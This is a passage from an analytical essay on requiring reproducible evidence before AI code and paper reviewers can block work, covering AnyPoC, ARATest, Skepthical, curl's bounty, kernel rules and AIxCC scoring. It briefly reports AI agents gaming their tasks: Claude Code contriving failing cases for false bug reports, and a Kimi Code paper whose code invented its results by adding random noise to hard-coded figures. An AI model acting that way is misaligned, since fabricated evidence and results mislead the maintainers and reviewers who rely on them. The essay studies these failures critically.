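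If agents could build cases only for the 74%, and succeeded as often as Codex did on WitnessGym (69%), they would demonstrate about half of the bugs that maintainers fix. AnyPoC had similar success rates, 50% and 54%, on the true reports that people had filed. The studies covered different kinds of software, so the match may be a coincidence, but half is probably a more realistic expectation than 69% for a reviewer on an ordinary project.

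An agent can sometimes demonstrate a hardware-specific bug without the hardware. AnyPoC found that the part of the LLVM compiler that produces code for recent Nvidia chips reversed the sign of certain numbers. A test can catch a bug like this by inspecting the instructions the compiler produces, without running them on the chip. An agent can also build a failing case for slow code if the slowdown is large enough. In Firefox, AnyPoC timed the same operation on two pieces of text, and it took 165 milliseconds on one and 5 on the other. A slowdown of a few per cent would be much harder to demonstrate, because run times normally vary by about that much.

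Design and maintainability problems usually can't be demonstrated with a failing case. Suppose a change copies a 200-line function instead of reusing it. Every test passes, and the harm comes a year later when someone fixes a bug in one copy and forgets the other. PROBE's judges had to reject any finding about style, naming or documentation that had no effect on the running program. That rule suits a benchmark of bugs, but it would exclude problems that matter in a review.

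Agarwal had a similar problem when reviewing the text of the C++ standard, which cannot be executed. Several agents agreed that the text had a defect, but it turned out to be a deliberate decision recorded only in a proposal's revision list. Finding that record settled the question as firmly as a test would have. Most objections to a design have no such record, so under an evidence requirement they would remain advisory unless a person agreed and blocked the change in their own name.

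## Failing cases for research claims

Most of a research paper, like the text of the C++ standard, can't be run as code, but a reviewer can still often give the author something to check instead of an opinion.

### Objections that an author can check

The simplest failing case is a counterexample. If a lemma says that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the reviewer only has to give n = 40, which produces 1,681, or 41 × 41. A pair of graphs disproved a theorem in Bianchi's study in the same way. The main risk is that the counterexample violates an assumption the author stated earlier, such as that n is below 40.

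A reviewer can also recompute a number. One paper on training language models states that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the training times in its own table are 592.1 and 5,128.3, a ratio of 8.66. The paper's authors have confirmed this error, which He, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *From Prose to Properties*. The 8.4 matches a table in the first version of the training paper, so its authors may have updated the table but not the sentence.

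If a cited source contradicts the claim it is supposed to support, the reviewer can quote the source. For example, a paper might cite a trial as evidence that a drug works when the trial's abstract reports no effect. The author may reply that they meant a different result in the same trial, but then they have to say which one.

Reruns are harder to interpret. He and colleagues had agents rerun the released code for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations. On one random seed that the test required, an optimiser crashed in all four attempts. The researchers recorded this as inconclusive and noted that they had used a slightly newer version of Nvidia's CUDA software than the original authors specified. In reruns of another paper's code, one of three seeds gave a rate of 0.235, just above the permitted range of 0.13 to 0.23. The claim still held because it was about the average,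 which was 0.2075. A reviewer who ran only that seed could have reported a reproducible failure that didn't contradict the claim.

Finally, the paper may not match its own code or logs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that claims to have tested 87 benchmark programs. Its saved files support only 20, which nobody could have found by reading the paper alone.

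### How Skepthical checks a claim

Skepthical, the reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues, tries to produce several of these objections automatically. It checks the mathematics in five steps:

1. A model extracts the paper's central equations. For each one it copies the source text, notes whether units matter and writes a plan for checking it. It also has to list every numbered equation it left out, with a reason.
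2. A model from a different company compares the checking code with the printed equation. If the paper states an equation without deriving it, this model also compares it with the standard form, because a derivation can be consistent throughout and still start from a wrong equation.
3. A computer algebra program tests equalities, limits and series, and evaluates any equation with free symbols at ten random points. Another program checks that the units agree.
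4. A model combines the results of the previous two steps into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain.
5. A last model writes the report.

Using different companies' models for the first two steps makes it less likely that both will misread the same sign or exponent. But only the third step is mechanical, and a model still interprets its result.

The check on numbers relies less on models. Two models separately list numerical statements that code can test, such as percentages that should sum to 100. For each statement, they must quote at least eight consecutive words around the number. A program keeps only the statements on which both lists agree. A third model then extracts the number from the quoted passage without being given the number the others reported. If the numbers match, fixed code does the arithmetic and assigns a severity. Another model reads the whole paper for errors that these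 checks can't find, such as a quantity with different values in distant sections. The report marks that model's findings as not mechanically verified.

To check citations, a model picks up to ten important statements that rely on other papers, and the system downloads those papers from the preprint server arXiv. A cited book that isn't on arXiv is not checked. Another model reads each downloaded paper and chooses one of five verdicts, which include "supported", "contradicted" and "unrelated". It has instructions to use only the attached paper, not what it may remember about it. A second pass looks for up to three more statements that seem suspicious. The verdicts are still a model's interpretation, but the author can check them against the same papers.

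### What a mechanical check can get wrong

A program can do the algebra correctly and still reject a valid equation because it misinterprets a convention. Physicists often choose units in which the speed of light is 1, so that E = mc² becomes E = m. A unit check that doesn't allow for this will report an error. Similarly, √(x²) = x holds for any positive x but fails a random test at x = −2. If x is a mass, and the extraction step didn't record that masses are positive, the author receives a false objection based on a reproducible calculation.

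Comparing an equation with its standard form has the same weakness. It is meant to catch wrong prefactors and exponents, but these can also differ between legitimate conventions. For example, some statisticians divide by n to calculate a variance, and others by n − 1. Misread conventions may account for some of the mathematical findings on clean papers that the study classified as false, though nobody has counted how many.

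He and colleagues saw a small example of this in their experiment. They asked language models to report the difference between pairs of numbers, and 26 of the answers had the right size but the wrong sign. The instructions had not said which number to subtract from which.

### ARATest

ARATest, the tool that He and colleagues built, tries to settle such questions before any checking starts. It works on structured records that keep a paper's claims beside its tables and code. For each claim, someone writes a declaration that fixes which cases the claim covers (P), which quantities it compares (O) and how they should be related (Q). If R(x) is the recorded evidence for case x, the test is:

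for every x such that P(x): Q(x, O(R(x)))

One claim in the study is that a certain measure predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images better than a standard one. The claim covers four datasets, and the measure does better on all of them. On a fifth, ImageNet-v2, it scores 0.582 against the standard measure's 0.980, but the claim explicitly excludes that dataset. A reviewer that compared every row of the table would call the claim false. ARATest reports that the claim holds within its stated limits.

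A language model may write the declaration, but fixed code computes the verdict. For a claim about every case, the verdict is "violated" if any case fails, "holds" only if every case passes, and inconclusive otherwise. Each violation comes with a record of the numbers used to reach it, so an author can recompute the verdict without the original files.

The rules also allow for rounding. If a paper reports a gain of 21.8 points, calculated from scores of 79.1 and 57.3, the true gain could be up to 0.1 points higher or lower because both scores are rounded. This range is too wide to confirm or refute a figure stated to one decimal place, so the claim stays inconclusive. Seven of the 14 inconclusive claims in the main study were inconclusive for this reason.

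The researchers measured detection by planting 553 faults in tables from two papers. ARATest found all of them, while two reviewers based on a language model found 342 and 319. The gap partly reflects strict scoring. The better of these two reviewers missed 211 faults, but in 127 of those cases it correctly rejected the claim and pointed to a different faulty comparison.

ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls, and neither did the two language-model reviewers. He and colleagues call ARATest's result weak evidence. A tool with a 15% false-alarm rate would raise none on 19 independent controls about one time in 20. These controls weren't independent, since they came from the same two papers and appear to be one full set of comparisons and 18 smaller ones. The program that produced the correct answers also shared ARATest's code for reading tables, so both could have misread a table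 in the same way.

The results on unaltered papers are more informative about false alarms. ARATest reached a verdict on 40 of the 243 claims in 33 records and reported eight violations. Two were numerical errors that the papers' authors confirmed, and two were smaller mismatches in a table caption and a released dataset. The other four came from errors in the records, not the papers. The software that converted papers into records had swapped two column headings in one case and turned a cautious claim into a strict one in two others. If every violation had blocked a paper, half of the blocks would have been false, even though the checker made no arithmetic mistakes. With only eight violations, the true share of false blocks could be very different.

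He et al. require an agent that reruns code for a fresh experiment to reproduce the published value first, and to stop if it can't. They don't treat a failure in these experiments as a refutation, because the agent might have changed a metric or dropped a comparison. The result goes back to the user as feedback, along with the code and logs. Checking every paper this way would be expensive. In one campaign, only seven of 60 scheduled runs returned a complete report.

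### Objections to proofs

ARATest cannot check a general theorem, and formal proof software doesn't yet cover most economic theory. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) instead had OpenAI's Codex look for flaws in results that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed about how to discourage grade inflation. A person sorted through the objections, and numerical simulations served as a further check.

The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that a scheme's payments would balance. Koren writes that a single confident pass would have let that claim through. In the single-pass run, however, the model correctly declined to claim that its own scheme's payments balanced.

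A separate multi-agent system rejected a plan to reward instructors for grading honestly because the reward didn't depend on what the instructor had observed about the student. An instructor who gave everyone the same grade would do at least as well as an honest one. An objection like this is nearly as good as a counterexample, because the author can work through it in a few minutes.

Koren describes one problem, tackled by one person with one pair of models, and warns that the mathematics in the draft is unverified. The paper treats every model output as a lead to be checked, which is also a sensible way to treat a verifier's objections. An agent told to break a proof may produce an objection even if the proof is correct, just as Claude Code produced failing cases for almost all the false bug reports in the AnyPoC test. An objection can also be true but irrelevant. For example, a verifier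 might show that a lemma fails for an infinite class of students when the paper considers only finite classes.

### Reviewers who can see the code and logs

Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, then had each paper reviewed by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and by all three agents. The Stanford reviewer saw only the manuscript, while the agents also had read-only access to the paper's code, logs and results. On a ten-point scale, the agents' scores averaged 0.85 points lower than the Stanford reviewer's for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 lower for Codex's and 0.86 lower for Kimi Code's.

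The researchers take the fall in scores as a sign that access exposes weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of this because the reviewers and their instructions also differed. Kimi Code gave the papers an average of 5.7 and Codex gave the same papers 2.9. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access, all three groups of papers would have scored higher than they did from the manuscript alone.

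The researchers' own inspection of the files is more convincing. They found that 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's didn't match their code or results. Because people found these mismatches, the percentages don't show how often the automated reviewers noticed the same problems or reported ones that weren't there.

Under the reviewers' instructions, any number that doesn't match the results file is grounds for automatic rejection. An author can quickly check whether two numbers match, but a mismatch may only mean that someone saved the wrong version of the file. Nor does a match prove that anyone ran the experiment. One of Kimi Code's papers had benchmark figures written directly into its code, which generated "results" by adding random variation to them. The published numbers closely matched the invented ones. A reviewer who only compared the paper with its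 results file could easily have passed it.

### Objections without a failing case

Many of the most serious objections to a paper don't take any of these forms. Suppose a study attributes better grades to a new teaching method, but the classes that used it also had more experienced teachers. The reviewer can quote the sentence that reports this difference, but showing that experience explains the better grades would normally take another study.

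Weak experiments were more common than mismatched numbers in Codex's papers. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of them underpowered, for example because they used a single small dataset, while only 5% reported numbers that didn't match their own files. None of the 117 papers met the researchers' standard for a leading conference. A reviewer that could block papers only for mismatches would have stopped two of Codex's 39.

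A claim that a paper lacks novelty can only partly be checked. One of Claude Code's papers, on data cleaning, closely resembled an earlier method called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor compared against it. Anyone can confirm the omission by opening both papers. Deciding whether the paper is still new enough takes judgement, so the researchers left novelty out of their own inspection. Zubeldia and colleagues similarly left novelty and missing controls out of their benchmark because there is no clear right answer to score against.

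The argument for letting such objections block a paper is that the burden of proof is on the author. An author who claims that a teaching method works has to rule out the obvious alternative explanations, and a reviewer doesn't need to prove that one of them is true. If reviewers could block papers only for arithmetic errors and mismatches, they would pass a careful paper with a useless experiment but block a good one over a typo in a table.

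Almost every study lacks some control that a reviewer could ask for. A model can list ten missing controls in a few seconds, while the author may need months to address one. The 2.8-point gap between Codex's and Kimi Code's average scores also suggests that whether a paper is blocked on overall judgement would depend heavily on which model reviewed it.

Sending these objections to a person avoids that problem. An expert in the field can tell a fatal flaw from a routine limitation, and the author can argue with them. But Zhang and colleagues produced all 117 papers for about $1,000, and few organisations could find experts to judge objections at that rate. People who see similar complaints about every paper may also stop checking them carefully.

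It seems better to let the objection hold up the paper until a person rules on it than to give the model the final say. To limit these rulings, the reviewer should have to name a specific alternative explanation and a result that would rule it out. In the teaching example, that result could come from comparing classes whose teachers have similar experience. If the paper's data include each teacher's years of service, the reviewer can run the comparison. If the benefit disappears, the objection has a failing case.

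## Rules that require reproducible evidence before a report can block

Programmers had to decide how many unwanted warnings to tolerate long before language models reviewed code. Static analysis tools search a program for likely bugs without running it, and developers often ignore their warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons. Some warnings give developers nothing to act on, and others describe bugs that are possible in theory but never occur in practice. False positives can also make developers distrust the whole tool.

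### Google's limit on unwanted warnings

At Google, a warning is an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no action on it, even if the warning is true. A book on Google's engineering practices gives the example of a developer who leaves a real fault in the code because they don't understand the warning. A wrong warning can also be useful. One Java check flags calls to `contains` on a hash table, which stores values under keys, because the call searches the values and the programmer may have meant to search the keys. A programmer who did mean to search the values can still make the code clearer by writing `containsValue` instead.

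A new check at Google must produce fewer than 10% effective false positives, according to *Notes on code security at Google*, a summary by Sourcegraph, which sells code-search tools. Developers can press a "Not useful" button on a warning, and the team that wrote an unhelpful check improves or removes it.

Few of the automated reviewers described so far would meet that limit. In Andrew Morton's count for Sashiko, authors agreed to change their patch in 50% to 60% of cases, and Meta's 41 messages led to eight confirmed bugs. The limit would also be harder to enforce on a language model. A static analysis check looks for one pattern, so a team can remove it without affecting the others, but a language model has no list of separate checks. A team could instead track the model's findings by type, and stop one type from blocking if developers rarely act on it.

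Google's limit depends on a tool's track record, so individual warnings don't need proof. It works only while developers are free to ignore warnings, because blocked developers may comply with a wrong finding to get past the block. A team could therefore apply the limit before letting a type of finding block, keeping that type advisory until developers voluntarily make a change in response to nine in ten of its findings.

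### curl's bug bounty

Security reports on open-source software usually can't block a change, but they delay maintainers, who have to investigate each one. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for such reports in April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by January 2026 they had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was somewhat above 15% in earlier years but fell below 5% starting in 2025.

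Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, blamed AI-written reports, a fall in the quality of human reports, and reporters who exaggerated their findings. In response, the project stopped paying for reports but did not start requiring proof. It also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and kept its policy of banning people who submit AI-generated junk. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it, partly because it would discourage some people with real findings.

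Reports fell at first, although some junk still arrived, according to Stenberg's weekly summary of 12 February. In March the project returned to HackerOne. By late April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although almost all reporters now used AI.

Better models are a likelier explanation for this than the end of curl's bounty. Developers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and those projects had not all changed their rules at the same time as curl.

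Report quality recovered, but the work did not decrease because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 were not confirmed. At double the volume and a 15.5% confirmation rate, those 100 reports would become 200, with 31 confirmed and 169 unconfirmed. The unconfirmed reports are better than before, because many more of them identify an ordinary bug. In one April week, curl received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability, and Stenberg noted in his summary of that week that recent reports often describe plain bugs or unclear documentation. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, and Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg saying that the flood of credible reports put the team under pressure it had never experienced.

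### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run through HackerOne, funded curl's rewards. According to the policy history of the Internet Bug Bounty (2026), it paid only after a project's maintainers had acknowledged the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory naming the finder. This rule was stricter than any requirement for a failing case. A false report should therefore never have earned anything, yet over 95% of curl's reports in 2025 were not confirmed vulnerabilities.

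The rule protected the fund, but maintainers still had to read every report to find out whether it qualified. Reporters also lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. Stenberg similarly complained that curl's bounty made it easy to waste the project's time with little or no penalty.

The fund stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes this to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. In its own statement, the fund doesn't mention false reports and says that AI-assisted research now finds flaws faster than open-source projects can fix them. Requiring proof would not help with that, because the flaws are real. The pause also cut off reward money for other projects, including Node.js, which had taken part since 2016.

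### What Google and the Linux kernel ask for

Google pays for reports of flaws in the open-source software it releases. CSO Online (2026) reported on 20 March that Google would no longer accept AI-generated reports to this programme. In the statement it quotes, however, Google says only that it will require "higher-quality proof (like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch) for certain tiers". OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for testing open-source programs with large numbers of generated inputs. The quoted rule applies to human and AI reports alike. In its Android and Chrome programmes, Google now prefers a short report with "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to the announcement quoted by Security Affairs.

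The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lists four things as "absolutely necessary" in any security report: the affected versions, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs, and a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it happened. Developers need the reproducer partly to check that a fix works. They accept formats such as source code, a script, a list of steps or a file-system image, but not a program supplied only in compiled form.

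The kernel developers added a section on AI in the spring of 2026. Willy Tarreau, who proposed it in April, argued that reports nobody has checked by hand waste maintainers' time, while reports whose authors have verified the issue and the fix usually meet the required standard. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, applied the changes on 12 May. Under the new section, reporters should make sure their tool provides a reproducer and "test it thoroughly". If the tool can't produce one, or the reproducer doesn't work, readers should seriously question whether the report is valid. Reporters should also have the tool write a fix and test it. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't follow this advice.

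By September the document also listed duties for the AI assistants. An assistant must verify that the bug is real and prepare a report that includes "the reproducer or its status". This wording allows a report without a working reproducer, as long as the assistant discloses that.

Under the same document, reporters must also treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several people tend to find the same one, often on the same day. But they must not post the reproducer publicly, since attackers could use it. They should only mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. A maintainer may therefore at first see only a claim that a reproducer exists. AnyPoC's tests of Claude Code on false bug reports are a good reason to ask for the reproducer before doing anything else.

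The document also defines security bugs to exclude issues that nobody can reproduce, on the grounds that nobody could exploit them either. That claim is too strong, because an attacker could exploit a rare timing error that someone else failed to reproduce. The rule is more reasonable as a way of sorting reports, since the security list is for urgent flaws that attackers can easily exploit, and other bugs go through the normal public channels. Used this way, it works much like the division between blocking and advisory findings.

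Kernel developers don't require the same of Sashiko, whose reviews usually contain an argument but no reproducer. The difference is reasonable because Sashiko comments on unmerged patches whose authors are available and know the code, while a security report may concern a file that nobody has touched for years. But some kernel developers proposed that a patch shouldn't go in until its author has answered every question. Under that rule, Sashiko's findings would delay work more directly than an outsider's report does, and on weaker evidence.

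### A competition that charged for mistakes

None of these organisations fines reporters for being wrong, but the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, deducted points for wrong reports. In the 2025 final, teams entered automated systems that searched C and Java programs for flaws and tried to fix them. The organisers had planted many of the flaws.

According to the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a proof of vulnerability, which is the same thing as a proof of concept here, earned up to 2 points if it caused a reproducible crash and nothing if it didn't. A working patch earned up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could also earn up to 1 point by judging correctly whether a bug report from the organisers was true. For each program, the organisers added up the points and multiplied them by an accuracy multiplier:

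AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. A proof that didn't cause a reproducible crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that failed to fix any known flaw. A second valid proof of the same flaw earned nothing but didn't count as inaccurate.

| Share of submissions that were accurate | Points kept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
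| 90% | 99.99% |
| 70% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% |
| 30% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% |
| 5% | 18.5% |

The penalty is very small until most submissions are wrong. A system with five accurate proofs, each worth the full 2 points, and five inaccurate ones has 9.4 points. Another accurate proof would raise this to 11.5, and another inaccurate one would lower it to 9.1. Submitting a doubtful proof therefore raises the expected score if the proof has more than an 11% chance of being accurate. If all submissions are proofs worth the same number of points, this threshold never exceeds 12%, whatever the system's record. A system with no accurate submissions can guess without losing points, because its score is already zero.

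That leniency makes sense in a competition where software reruns each proof, because a wrong one takes up nobody's time. It also fits the earlier rule for a single finding, in which the threshold falls as false blocks do less harm. A project that used the same formula for reports that people have to read would penalize wrong ones far too lightly.

The same guide sets a much higher penalty for incorrectly stating which patch fixed which flaw. When a system paired a proof and a patch with full points, it earned 4 extra points if they belonged together and lost 4 if they didn't. Leaving the multiplier aside, a system should make such a claim only if it is more than 50% sure.

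Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, reports that its submissions were more than 90% accurate. If it calculated accuracy in the same way as the organisers, its mistakes barely lowered its score. The organisers' closing slides from AIxCC say that the teams together found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%), but DARPA gives 86%. Since 54 is 86% of 63, the two figures may be based on different counts of the known flaws. Every team had the same scoring, so the results can't show whether the multiplier made submissions more accurate.

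### Rules for merging code

curl has had less trouble with pull requests than with security reports. Stenberg explains that nobody needs to spend time on a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated checks. This is an evidence requirement for the person who proposes a change. An evidence requirement for a reviewer would apply the same idea to the person or program that objects to one.

The severity settings described at the start, such as CodeRabbit's option to block only on "critical" findings, don't require reproducible evidence, because the reviewer assigns the severity itself. A slightly stricter rule would let the reviewer block only if it named an input and traced its path through the code to the failure. That would stop vague complaints, but probably not the false claim about OpenSSL.

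A team that wants a real failing case can build the rule from parts GitHub already provides:

1. The reviewer posts all its findings as comments, and its own status check always returns neutral.
2. For a finding that it wants to block, the reviewer also submits a test.
3. A separate required check runs the test several times on the parent version and on the change.
4. The check fails only if the test passes every time on the parent and fails every time on the change. Otherwise it returns neutral and the finding stays advisory.
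5. The author can fix the code, or dismiss the test by stating that it expects the wrong behaviour.

This version covers only regressions. A test for a new feature would have to cite a written requirement instead. A bug that predates the change wouldn't block it, which is usually right.

The fifth step matters because the first four would not stop false alarms caused by intended changes, like those at Meta. The author's statement also leaves a record, so if a dismissed test turns out to have been right, the team can find out which dismissals were careless.

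### Choices that every rule has to make

The rules described here differ mainly in what counts as evidence and who has to check it.

| Rule | Evidence required | Who checks it | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty, until March 2026 | A fix and a published advisory | The project's maintainers | No payment |
| Google's open-source rewards | An OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch, for certain tiers | Google, or whoever merges the patch | Presumably no reward at that tier |
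| Linux kernel security reports | A tested reproducer | The reporter, then maintainers | Maintainers may ignore the report |
| AI Cyber Challenge | A reproducible crash | The organisers' software | No points and a lower multiplier |
| Agarwal's search for flaws | A test that demonstrates the flaw | Agents, with a person reviewing the final findings | No disclosure |

The party making a claim normally produces the evidence for it. A team can also wait for a crash before anyone makes a claim about its cause. Google does this when OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw and passes the crash details to CodeMender, an agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch. Google adopted extra checks on the patches because many maintainers had received AI-written patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them.

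Someone other than the reporter should rerun the case. A merged patch is the most convincing evidence in the table because a maintainer has accepted it, but getting one takes up the time that the rule is supposed to save. Reproducing the failure in OSS-Fuzz takes less time. If the test set-up existed before the report, the reporter also had less opportunity to contrive it.

Most of the rules are harsh on findings without a test case, but Agarwal's let a candidate with a strong argument and no successful test continue to the last round of review with a flag. Nobody would disclose it to the affected project until a test had confirmed it. Agarwal also rented cloud machines for tests that needed a particular platform or more memory than one workstation had, which seems a better first response than giving up on the finding.

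Exemptions from these rules are harder to write. The text of the C++ standard can't be run, so Agarwal accepted other evidence, such as two compilers that behave differently or a decision by the standards committee. Under the kernel's rule, by contrast, an issue is probably not a security bug if its fix can't be tested because it depends on rare hardware. Such a flaw would affect few people, so this may be a sensible use of maintainers' time, but it wouldn't suit a company that sells that hardware.

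The AI Cyber Challenge let systems submit a patch without proof of a vulnerability, and the organisers tested the patch against proofs that they and the other teams had collected. The systems patched 11 previously unknown Java flaws, three of them with no proof attached. A code reviewer could similarly offer a small fix when it can't build a failing case. The author may find the fix easier to judge than an argument that the bug exists, but a plausible fix for a bug that doesn't exist can introduce a new one.

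Any rule also needs someone who can overrule it, both when it blocks a change and when it rejects a finding. On GitHub, a person with write permission can dismiss a block. Fewer rules let a person reinstate a finding that the process has rejected, as happened with the lcms2 flaw in Agarwal's campaign.

Logs are most useful for rejected findings. A team sees at once that it has fewer false blocks, but a real bug whose report was rejected shows up only months later and looks like any other bug. If the team has kept the rejected findings, someone can check whether one of them described the bug. Agarwal kept a file on each candidate and, for OpenSSL, 56 written rules, each with a note of the mistake that prompted it.

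### The case for the rule and the objections to it

A language model can write a plausible objection in seconds that a person may need an hour to refute. Requiring evidence shifts much of that work to the party making the claim, which is best placed to specify the suspected failure. This argument is strongest for reports from strangers, who do the extra work on their own computers and at their own expense. A team that runs its own reviewer still has to do the work, but it uses computing instead of its programmers' time.

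None of the organisations above has published a controlled comparison of its reports with and without such a rule. curl's confirmation rate tripled without the rule. Tarreau's observation that verified reports are usually good may only mean that careful people verify their reports, and Agarwal never tested the method without the compulsory test. The case for the rule therefore rests on the experiments in the earlier sections, and on running a test being much less work than settling an argument.

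Requiring reproducible evidence can prevent valid reports from blocking a change, since agents may be able to demonstrate only about half of the bugs that maintainers fix. Those reports can still appear as advisory comments, but that helps only if the code's authors act on them. Where a missed defect could be disastrous, as in pacemaker software, it makes more sense to let a person block the change on a good argument alone.

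Reviewers may also concentrate on whatever is easiest to demonstrate. The AI Cyber Challenge awarded the same 2 points for any reproducible crash, however little harm the flaw could do, which gave systems an incentive to look for the easy ones first. Similarly, people who report bugs to curl often present ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The remedy is to ask for evidence of harm as well. Kernel developers want a plain, checkable statement of what an attacker gains, such as a particular administrative permission, without a list of speculative consequences. After confirming nine flaws, Agarwal's agents debated their severity and lowered the score for eight.

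The rule also gives a reviewer a reason to contrive a case, as Claude Code did for most of the false bug reports in the AnyPoC test. Rerunning the case doesn't always expose this, so someone also has to check whether the input is realistic and the expected result is right. That brings back some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid. Even so, the author of a change can usually tell within minutes that a test expects the wrong delivery charge, but could spend a whole afternoon checking a comment like "this may break existing pricing logic".
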